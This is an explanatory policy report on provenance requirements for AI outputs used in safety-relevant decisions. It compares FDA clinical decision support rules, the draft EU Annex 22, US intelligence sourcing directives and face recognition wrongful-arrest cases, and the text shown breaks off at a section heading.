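# Provenance requirements for AI outputs used in safety-relevant decisions

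## What is the provenance of an AI output, and when does an output decide rather than advise?

The provenance of an AI output is its recorded origin: which version of a model produced it, from which inputs and retrieved sources, under which settings, through which processing steps, and with which people involved. A provenance requirement is a rule that somebody must be able to show this origin, either before relying on the output or after something has gone wrong. Such rules matter most where an error can hurt people. For example, according to *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, the American drug maker Purolea had AI agents write its product specifications and production records and failed to review them. Anyone who governs such uses must determine whether people can trace an output and, if they cannot, how much may depend on it.

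An output's provenance record is the stored data that someone can later use to establish the output's provenance. An output is untraceable when this record is missing, incomplete or unverifiable. The term describes only the state of the record, so an untraceable output may still be excellent.

The hospital dose example is an invented case. A doctor is treating a serious infection with an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood, so patients with weak kidneys need less of it. An AI assistant in the hospital's record system reads the patient's file, fetches passages from the hospital's dosing guidelines and proposes 400 mg every 24 hours. Too much of the drug could damage the patient's hearing, and too little could let the infection spread.

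### Why finished text carries no trace of its origin

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's parameters, the many numbers set during training. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is.

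In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input before the model runs. In the hospital, the input would be a single sequence of tokens containing the doctor's request, extracts from the patient's file and a few paragraphs of guideline. The dose is not guaranteed to come from the pasted guideline, because it may equally reflect something in the training data.

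The doctor therefore sees the same 400 mg on the screen regardless of how the assistant produced it. The assistant may have combined the current guideline with this morning's kidney test. It may also have used a guideline that the hospital withdrew last year, a kidney test from before the patient fell ill, or no guideline at all.

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, built this situation in miniature. Belay trained small neural networks to take four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and to reach an answer *y* through two intermediate values:

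*z*₂ = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 16, *z*₃ = (5*z*₂ + *d*) mod 16, *y* = *z*₃ mod 8,

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1) a network passes through 4 and then 5, and answers 5. If the experimenter overwrites the 4 with a 12, the network passes through 12 and then 13, and still answers 5, because 13 leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 8. An observer who has only the answer cannot tell the two runs apart.

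To make the difference visible, Belay had to add trusted instruments that logged each intermediate value with a cryptographic tag, and a text generator that favoured certain synonyms depending on the logged value. For both network designs, a detector then recovered the right value from the wording in all 128 matched pairs of a public test and all 128 of a sealed one. But these were toy models with the pathway built in. Belay also trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on the answer alone, and probes of the one chosen for the search found no intermediate state that qualified. So for the models a hospital can buy, evidence of origin has to come from records kept alongside the text.

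Somebody also has to keep provenance records while the system runs, because asking the same question later may produce a different answer. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), a review of methods for extracting findings from medical papers, points out that one document can yield different results under different settings and model versions. The document can also be corrected or retracted, independently of any change to the system.

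In many organisations the pieces of an output's provenance exist but are scattered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant, similar to the one in the dose example, that drafts visit notes and follow-up plans for doctors. Months after its introduction, a safety team notices late follow-up on abnormal test results. The team needs to know which version was running, with what instructions and settings, and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged, but these details are spread across vendor documents, configuration screens, tracking tools and emails. The paper proposes an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who or what did each step, which an outsider can use to reconstruct events. The record should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected, though not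 necessarily prevented.

### What output provenance is not

"Provenance" in AI often refers to the history of data, especially training data. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page in a security guide, uses IBM's definition of it as a historical record of where data originated and how it moved through various processes. The history of the training data is the same for every answer a model gives, whereas output provenance changes from one answer to the next. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of a decade of work on the subject, concludes that unless an active process preserves information about sources, it is lost in the parameters during training, and nobody can then attribute an output to the sources that influenced it. A hospital with a full list of the training documents would still not know why the assistant wrote 400. Retrieved documents, however, are part of an output's provenance,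 because they enter when the model answers and a system can log them.

A watermark identifies text as AI-written through a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector can find. On the proposed dose, it would confirm only that an AI wrote the text, which the doctor already knows. C2PA, a technical standard for digital content, provides more of the provenance the doctor needs, because it binds signed statements about origin and editing history to a file. But a signed statement that a certain program made the file doesn't show which guideline and which kidney test were used to make it.

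A model's explanation of its output is easy to mistake for provenance. If the doctor asks for reasons, the assistant will produce a sensible paragraph about kidney function, perhaps with a citation. That paragraph is more generated text, and it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the output. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) warns that asking a model where its answer came from gives no guarantee and often gives a wrong result. It proposes searching for a small part of the input that by itself makes the model return the same answer. Others can repeat this test, but passing it proves only that the passage is enough to yield the answer, not that the model relied on it the first time.

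An output's provenance does not determine its accuracy. A dose with a perfect record may be wrong because someone mistyped the patient's body weight, and an untraceable dose may be exactly right. The record lets the hospital find out which input to check and which other patients received doses from the same faulty guideline. The hospital could also test the assistant on a thousand past cases to measure how often it is right, which would justify some confidence in the system but would not reveal whether the assistant read the right kidney test for this patient.

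### Decision provenance

A record of one output covers only part of the chain of events that leads to an injury. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed recording the whole chain. They define decision provenance as information that exposes the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its flow-on effects through other systems. They criticised accountability research for looking mostly inside the algorithm. Real systems consist of many components under different owners, and data usually can't be traced once it passes from one component or organisation to the next. A faulty sensor can cause serious disruption several systems away, where nothing links the disruption to the sensor.

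Singh and colleagues compare the idea to tracking goods through a supply chain, which lets each firm answer to the next and the manufacturer answer to regulators and customers. In the dose example, the chain starts before the model, with the laboratory that ran the kidney test and the nurse who entered the weight, and continues through the pharmacy to the patient. The records help an investigator afterwards, and the system can also use them while it runs, for example to reject data that came through an unreliable source.

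Bekavac and Mayer (2026) show how such a chain breaks in their study of the social network X, which has voluntarily published much of the code that selects posts for its users. They started from the posts a user sees and traced each decision back to its source through a repository of roughly 615,000 lines. They hit 13 dead ends, where the code depends on models, services, label lists or configuration values that the release does not contain. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and became harder to inspect when X added its language model Grok to them. In places, an auditor can establish only that the code calls Grok and which signals it returns. A hospital has the same kind of boundaries when it buys its assistant from a vendor that rents the model from a developer.

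### Safety-relevant decisions and degrees of influence

A safety-relevant decision is one in which an error can injure or kill someone, or remove a protection against injury. Examples include choosing a dose and switching off an alarm. Arrests are a borderline case, although a wrongful arrest does expose a person to force. This report includes them mainly because police have long and useful experience with an advice-only rule. US federal policy also groups medicine with policing. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), presumes AI to be "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for treating patients or identifying criminal suspects. That category also covers matters beyond safety, including credit, housing and civil rights.

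An output can influence such a decision to different degrees, and engineers have long graded automation on scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea remote control to today's levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, a collaborator shares it, a consultant gives guidance when the agent asks, an approver signs off on consequential actions or clears obstacles, and an observer can only watch or stop the agent. The paper treats the level as the designer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is.

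For a single output that bears on a single decision, a coarser scale is enough.

| Degree of influence | In the hospital dose example | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading | The doctor reads the assistant's summary, then works out a dose from the guideline and the file | Advisory |
| Recommendation that a person checks | The doctor compares the proposed 400 mg with the guideline and the kidney test before deciding | Advisory |
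| Recommendation that a person merely approves | The doctor sees 400 mg and clicks "accept" | Deciding |
| Automatic action | The system sends the order to the pharmacy by itself | Deciding |

An AI output is advisory when it may inform a named person, who must decide on grounds they can check. It decides when it settles the matter, either formally or because nobody checks it in practice. A signature alone does not make a use advisory, because a person can approve an output without checking it. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping" by approvers, and remark that the risks of an agent that needs only a simple approval resemble those of an agent that needs none. Advisory use also carries risk, since a misleading summary can send a doctor to the wrong guideline. OMB counts the risks of AI that merely informs a decision along with those of AI that automates it.

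Courts and agencies outside the field of safety have drawn a similar line. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a "determining role". Part of its reasoning effectively concerned provenance. If SCHUFA were right, it would not have to explain to applicants how it produced their scores, and the banks, which would have to, would generally lack the information. A hospital that uses an AI assistant bought from a vendor could similarly have to explain an output without having the information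 to do so.

The test in British law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

The US government's personnel office gives the most explicit test, which applies to hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" and tells agencies to identify what actually supplies the justification for a decision. Officials have made the decision if they read the applicant's documents and would reach the same result from them alone, but not if they restate the AI's rationale without checking it, regardless of what the form records. Kupor adds that officials can supply their own justification only if they can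 trace and open the underlying documents.

Under this test, a hospital doctor can check a dose in two ways. The doctor can trace it back to the guideline and kidney result that produced it, or ignore its source and work out the dose afresh, which is slower and loses much of the benefit the hospital bought the assistant for. If the output can't be traced, only the second way is possible, and busy ward staff will be tempted to skip it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it, makes that temptation stronger.

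Suppose the doctor asks where the 400 mg came from and nobody can show it, because the log doesn't include a guideline and the vendor has since replaced the model. The figure could still be correct. May the doctor use it as a reason to open the guideline, as a number to compare with a fresh calculation, as an order to sign, or not at all?

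## Which safety rules already limit AI output to advice, and on what grounds?

The main rules for clinical software, drug manufacturing, intelligence analysis and aviation limit how far people may rely on an output, but on different grounds, and none includes a general rule that untraceable output may only be used as advice. Under US law, the limit for clinical software depends on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. In a European draft for drug factories, it depends on whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. American intelligence analysts must cite the sources behind their judgments, whatever tools they used. European aviation guidance grades systems by how much they do without a person.

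### Clinical software in the United States

Software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment is normally a medical device under US law, and its maker may need FDA's permission before selling it. In December 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January, explains how FDA reads the exemption. A software function escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

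1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
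4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern the input data. The hospital's dosing assistant would meet them, because FDA counts a single laboratory result in a patient's file as medical information, whereas it counts a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The fourth criterion is close to a statutory definition of advisory use.

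FDA recommends that makers meet it by stating the product's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should list the medical information the product needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it and what quality it must have. They should describe how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the people in the data resemble the patient being treated. The output should also show the relevant facts about this patient and flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected input. FDA also wants makers to identify the sources, for example a guideline with its date or version, and to show the clinician how the software applied its logic to the patient.

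Much of this describes the product and is identical for every patient. The output provenance is the inputs used, the version of the guideline and the way the two were matched. Two of FDA's examples show that such information can determine whether a program is treated as a device. One program ranks cancer drugs for a patient and the other ranks depression treatments, both by analysing the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. Both have clear users, patients and inputs, and both leave the doctor time to think. The cancer program also identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient. The depression program gives the doctor neither, and it is the only one of the two that FDA treats as a device.

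A third example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance, but it fails the fourth criterion because doctors cannot learn which items in the patient's file it considers, how independent the development and validation data were, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. A large training set and good results therefore do not exempt it from FDA's oversight.

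FDA also considers whether a program's sources are well understood and accepted. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis from clinical guidelines. But it intends to regulate the same program if the diagnosis draws on information that nobody can verify as coming from such sources. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, class this as a failure of the second criterion. This is the closest the guidance comes to a pure provenance test, because a program can fail it even when the information is correct. A dose that a language model produced from its training data, without retrieving a guideline, would seem to have the same defect.

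The fourth criterion concerns what a clinician can review when deciding. The guidance contains no recommendation to keep a log. An assistant could meet the criterion by showing the doctor the right guideline and kidney test, even if it stored nothing and no one could trace its output a month later. A complete log on the vendor's server does not help a doctor who cannot open it.

Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, whatever it discloses. FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review anything, and that automation bias grows under such pressure. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can therefore escape regulation, but one that predicts an event within 24 hours cannot. FDA draws the same line between chronic back pain and acute back pain after an injury. Its 2022 guidance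 put the time limit under the third criterion. According to the law firm Covington's commentary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), moving the limit leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged, and FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. That uncertainty would affect the hospital, because the same assistant could be used both to adjust an antibiotic on the morning round, which probably leaves time for review, and to choose the first dose for a patient with sepsis, which may not.

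Proposing a single dose is a further problem for the assistant, because FDA considers software to fail the third criterion if it gives a specific output or directive rather than a list of options. FDA makes an exception if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The software is still legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements against it. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The exception makes the fourth criterion more important, because when the software shows only one answer, little except the doctor's ability to review its basis keeps that answer advisory.

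A product that fails a criterion falls under the device rules, where the maker may have to show that it is safe and effective. It can still reach patients, and it may give a definite diagnosis rather than only advice. FDA has regulated programs that analyse scans and heart signals this way for many years. The exemption therefore gives makers a choice between letting the doctor check the reasoning and showing the regulator that the product works.

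None of this is specific to generative AI. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, and FDA mentions AI techniques as one of several methods a maker might need to summarise. It remains unsettled how a maker should explain the basis of a recommendation from a model with billions of parameters.

### Generative AI in European drug manufacturing

European regulators have proposed a much blunter rule for drug factories. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules drug makers follow to keep every batch safe and consistent. According to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), its inspectors were revising the GMP annex on computerised systems in 2025 when they decided that AI needed its own annex. The European Commission put the draft out for comment from July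 to October 2025. The draft, *Annex 22*, also belongs to PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates that helped write it.

The draft covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, so they do not keep learning during use, and deterministic, so they give identical outputs for identical inputs. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use them in non-critical applications if people with adequate qualifications and training are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose.

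Taken literally, the draft is stricter than a rule limiting language models to advice, because a model that only informs a person's critical decision is still in use in a critical application. The draft distinguishes kinds of work by the word "direct", which is open to dispute. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) compares two tasks in the investigation of deviations, which are departures from a factory's approved procedure. A model might retrieve and summarise similar past cases for the investigator, or it might determine the probable root cause. Both tasks use the same model and records, but the second requires far more evidence that the model is competent.

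The argument for determinism is that when a manufacturer validates a system, it claims that the system will keep behaving as it did in testing. Drapeau agrees that this is the purpose of validation but denies that it requires identical outputs. Drug makers already validate biological assays whose results vary, and they rely on people, who vary more. They control that variation by measuring it, setting limits, training staff and naming someone who is accountable. On this view, the problem with language models is a combination of varying outputs, training data the user cannot inspect, unreliable signs of confidence, little ability to reconstruct why an output occurred, and changes the vendor makes without asking.

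Four sections of the draft, for example, set sensible requirements for a small classifier that accepts or rejects products. Drapeau explains why a language model would struggle to meet each one.

| Section of draft Annex 22 | What the manufacturer should do | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 6, test data | Keep test data out of training, log access to it, and separate the staff who have seen it from those who train the model | The user cannot show that the test cases, or near copies of them, were absent from a web-scale training set |
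| 8, explainability | During testing, record which features of the data contributed to each classification, and review them before approving the results | A model's account of its reasoning may not be faithful |
| 9, confidence | Log a confidence score for each test result, and consider marking very uncertain cases "undecided" | The probability of a token does not measure whether the statement is true |
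| 10, operation | Document and assess every change to the model or its surroundings, and detect unauthorised changes | A vendor may alter a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing |

Three of these four difficulties concern missing information: where the training data came from, what produced a particular answer, and which version was running. Making the model deterministic would not supply that information. A manufacturer that runs its own language model can remove most of the randomness by fixing how the software picks tokens, but it still would not know what the developer trained the model on. A hospital or factory could also make the outputs of a model that varies from run to run traceable by logging every input, setting and random choice. Determinism helps an investigator check whether the model really gave a disputed answer by running it again, but only if there is a record of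 the input and version used.

The draft also calls for relatively little output provenance in daily operation, though it covers records at length. The feature and confidence records in sections 8 and 9 apply to the testing stage. Once a model is running, records about individual outputs come mainly from human review.

Sections 3.3 and 10.5 govern that review. Section 3.3 applies when a model gives input to a person's decision and the manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model. The manufacturer should then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Under section 10.5, it should also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer tested the model, staff may have to review or test every output according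 to a procedure. Drapeau describes these rules as requiring stronger assurance about the person when assurance about the model is weaker.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a case that shows a weakness in that exchange. A drug company used an AI tool to classify deviations by risk. Each classification looked plausible, and the quality team approved them all. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model scored events low when words such as "sterile" were missing, including some events that should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before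 anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

This is a single anecdote about an unnamed client, but the mechanism is plausible. The reviewers saw one output at a time, and the error was visible only across many, so checking every output would not have caught it. A record linking each classification to the site and to the model's training data might have revealed it.

At a meeting in February 2026, trade associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI in critical uses within a robust risk-based framework. The minutes (EMA, 2026) record about 1,300 public comments on the draft and no regulatory position yet on the associations' requests. When EMA announced a workshop for 30 June and 1 July, it acknowledged that the consultation suggested support for allowing such models and said it was seeking expert views on guardrails, which are technical controls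 that prevent or contain bad outputs (*Good manufacturing practice*, 2026).

EMA asked what form of human oversight manufacturers would still need once guardrails were in place, and whether that oversight would be enough for accuracy, traceability and accountability. It asked whether there are critical decisions that no combination of guardrails and oversight could make safe. It also asked how a manufacturer can see changes and carry out independent audits when the model runs in a supplier's cloud. The workshop's first day was open, and the second was a closed session for the drafting group. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations for all six topics, although EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. The drafters will need to allow for the speakers' affiliations when they weigh the evidence.

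Drapeau, an AI consultant to manufacturers, expects that any relaxation of the rules would leave the final decision with a qualified person. He proposes that factories qualify each person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and requalify them whenever the system, version or task changes. Managers would test whether reviewers can spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. This is more substantial than a general instruction to review carefully. It also depends on provenance, because managers who don't know which version is running can't know whether their reviewers are qualified to use it. Drapeau concedes that reviewers must catch failures in finished text that carries no reliable trace of how the model produced it.

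Annex 22 is still a draft and is not binding. In August 2026, EMA's inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year, and on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft. The published draft still excluded generative AI from critical uses, but EMA had publicly called that exclusion into question.

### Sourcing rules in US intelligence

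Intelligence reports can lead to military action, so an error in one can kill people. US intelligence agencies have long had a provenance rule for individual judgments, whether or not AI contributed to them. The rule is ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

The directive requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text of a covered report cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The note must give the originator, title, date, page number if any, and an unambiguous identifier that lets a reader retrieve the source. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. They must also describe anything that bears on the source's quality, such as possible deception or the age of the information. If a source may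 change or disappear, such as a web posting, phone conversation or chat transcript, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For a report whose judgments hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

In an emergency, ODNI lets an agency circulate a report without full sourcing so that readers can act before checking the sources, but the agency must reissue the report with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. FDA instead withdraws its exemption for advisory software when a decision is urgent, because a hurried clinician cannot check the basis for the software's advice.

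ICD 206 restricts how analysts can use an unsourced claim from a chatbot, although it never tells them to treat AI output as advice. If an assistant retrieves three field reports and summarises them, the analyst can open and cite the reports. If it makes a claim without sources, the analyst can preserve the transcript, which proves that the model produced the claim but gives readers no way to judge the evidence for it. Citing the transcript might therefore meet the directive's formal requirements while defeating its purpose. A companion standard, ICS 206-01, covers citations to publicly and commercially available information and to open-source intelligence.

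In January 2025 the intelligence agencies received a directive on AI, ICD 505, or ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It sets provenance requirements for both AI systems and their outputs. Agencies must track the provenance of AI throughout its life and enter each model in a central registry. They must also maintain data traceability from AI inputs to AI-derived outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must design and deploy AI so that analysts can comply with ICD 206. AI must be auditable, and staff must be able to review, challenge, reject or replace its recommendations. Intelligence staff remain responsible for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI.

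The directive sets no penalty for an output that cannot be traced, and the word "practicable" gives agencies considerable latitude. Except for its section on a common risk framework, the directive does not apply to an unmodified AI tool that is free to the public when staff use it on the same terms as everyone else and follow applicable laws and policies. An analyst's use of a free public chatbot could therefore fall outside the traceability requirement, although ICD 206 would still apply to the finished report.

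A White House framework of October 2024, the companion to National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), set a more specific restriction. It prohibited agencies from disseminating intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless the reports carried a warning sufficient for readers to recognise this. Readers then had to decide how far to trust such a report.

That prohibition has probably lapsed. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It names neither the framework nor any intelligence directive, but the framework was NSM-25's companion document and so almost certainly counts as associated guidance.

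ICD 505's status is less certain. Its legal authority comes from the National Security Act and other laws, which NSPM-11 does not change. But by its own description it advances the goals of the two 2024 documents, and its risk framework incorporates their restrictions. That framework was the only part of ICD 505 that covered free public tools, so the gap for chatbots may now be wider. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies to match it once new guidance appears, which suggests that existing directives remain in force until then. If ICD 505 remains in force, agencies still have a duty similar to the lapsed one. They must tell recipients, for instance through a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless operational, source-protection or security reasons prevent it. ICD 206 does not depend on NSM-25.

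The new memorandum does not require agencies to be able to trace an AI output. It relies on testing and on the accountability of commanders and agency heads. It does help with provenance in one clause, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would protect them from the unannounced version changes that are a problem for drug makers. The memorandum also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, which should be as consistent as appropriate with OMB's rules for civilian agencies. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a response from a privacy group, dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service. The older sourcing rule still applies, although a specific ban relevant to provenance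 is gone.

### What the rules turn on

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguished three levels of AI authority in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. Level 1 systems assist a person, either by augmenting what they perceive (1A) or by supporting their decisions (1B). Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, either cooperating under that person's direction (2A) or collaborating more freely (2B). Level 3 is advanced automation. EASA also wants operators to be able to record and retrieve the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after a flight or an accident. These recordings are provenance records, but keeping them does not change a system's level, which depends on how people and the system share decisions and actions.

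In the other three fields, the conditions and the consequences of failing them differ as follows.

| Rule | Condition | Consequence of not meeting it | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | The clinician can review the basis of the recommendation, and has time to | FDA regulates the product as a device | Reviewability |
| Draft Annex 22, scope | The model is static and gives identical outputs for identical inputs | Non-critical work only, with a qualified person responsible | Determinism |
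| Draft Annex 22, sections 3.3 and 10.5 | The manufacturer has tested the model fully | Monitored operators, records, and possibly a check of every output | Testing |
| ICD 206 | Readers can find the source behind each judgment | The agency needs an exemption, or adds the sources within 30 days in an emergency | Provenance |
| ICD 505 | The agency maintains traceability from inputs to outputs as far as practicable | None specified | Provenance |

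FDA and the draft Annex 22 treat output that fails their tests in opposite ways. FDA scrutinizes a recommendation more closely if the doctor cannot review it, and after that scrutiny the recommendation may carry more authority than advice. The draft restricts output that a factory cannot reproduce to less important work, where a person checks it, regardless of the test evidence. Drapeau notes that FDA observed the drafting of Annex 22, and that FDA's own 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug regulation uses a third method, a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use.

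FDA's approach lets patients benefit from an accurate tool that nobody can fully explain, but it depends on tests that may not cover unusual patients or the next version of the model. The draft doesn't depend on such tests, but it gives up any help a language model could provide with critical decisions, including catching errors.

US rules and the logic of Annex 22 would lead to different results in the hospital if the vendor could not show which guideline or kidney test lay behind any of the assistant's doses. In the United States, the vendor could not rely on the exemption for decision support, but it could seek FDA authorisation with evidence from clinical studies. A hospital that borrowed the logic of Annex 22, which applies only to manufacturing, would not use the assistant for dosing at all, but might let it draft appointment letters.

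Neither approach fully covers a doctor who has a single 400 mg dose figure with no explanation. FDA and the draft Annex 22 classify products and uses in advance, and one missing log entry does not turn a product into a device. Only ICD 206 applies to each claim separately. An equivalent hospital rule would let the doctor use the figure as a prompt to open the guideline, but would not let anyone record it as the reason for the dose.

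FDA's exemption, the draft's review sections and ICD 505 also share the assumption that people who can check an output will do so. FDA cites automation bias as a reason to exclude urgent decisions, but does not treat it as disqualifying when the clinician has time. A clinician with time may still accept an output without checking it.

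## Does output labelled advisory stay advisory?

Output labelled advisory often does not stay advisory. Many US police departments tell officers that a face recognition match is only a lead, yet officers have arrested people on little more than a match. In experiments, clinicians who were free to ignore an AI's advice still did worse when the advice was wrong. Output seems more likely to stay advisory when the label comes with a specific check that the user has the means to carry out.

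### A lead that became an arrest

A face recognition system turns the face in a picture into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of stored pictures, such as mugshots and driving licence photographs. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a list of the closest faces. The score measures how alike two templates are, not the probability that the pictures show the same person. If the person in the picture is not in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong.

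Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June 2026 over an arrest that began with such a search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the story. On 2 November 2023, at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The photo was low-resolution and showed a face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated images of the suspect to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face recognition program. O'Connell's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

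O'Connell's department had a written policy that face recognition results were "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own identification. He looked for other evidence, and much of it pointed away from Dillon. Dillon told him by phone that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer.

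According to the complaint, O'Connell left all of this out of his warrant application. The application relied on the 93% match and on the manager, who had picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home that month. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The manager's choice depended on the match, so it was not the second piece of evidence it appeared to be. When the software picks the wrong person, it picks someone who resembles the culprit. The police then choose photographs of other people who resemble that person, and these people tend to look less like the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit well will therefore tend to choose the same innocent person as the software. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it asked a second doctor to confirm the 400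 mg dose and showed that doctor only the assistant's summary of the patient.

O'Connell also knew very little about where the match came from. The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not tell him how many candidates the search returned, what scores the others received or how poor the picture was, and there is no indication that he asked. It is now unclear even which system produced the match. The original suit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), stated that the sergeant had used FACES, a database that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for agencies across the state. The amended version, filed five weeks later, drops the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant and refers only to an unnamed face recognition database, without giving a reason.

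The Pinellas office had meanwhile replied to the original suit that face recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that officers must always investigate independently, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It called the affair "a people problem" and placed liability solely on any officer who treated the result as grounds for arrest. It also pointed to an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, had taken the same position before the suit. He told Action News Jax that he "would probably kick" an officer out of his office for offering him a hit as grounds for arrest.

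Both sheriffs described the policy correctly. But Dillon's lawyers allege that Waters's sergeant passed on the 93% figure without any such warning. They also point out that the Jacksonville Beach policy told officers a match was insufficient but did not explain what evidence they needed before arranging a photo lineup or asking for a warrant.

People can also leave out a warning when they pass a result on. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that face recognition software had identified her, but not who ran the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only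 that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Nothing they were told showed that a machine had been involved, so they had no reason to apply a rule about machine output.

### How often officers skip the check

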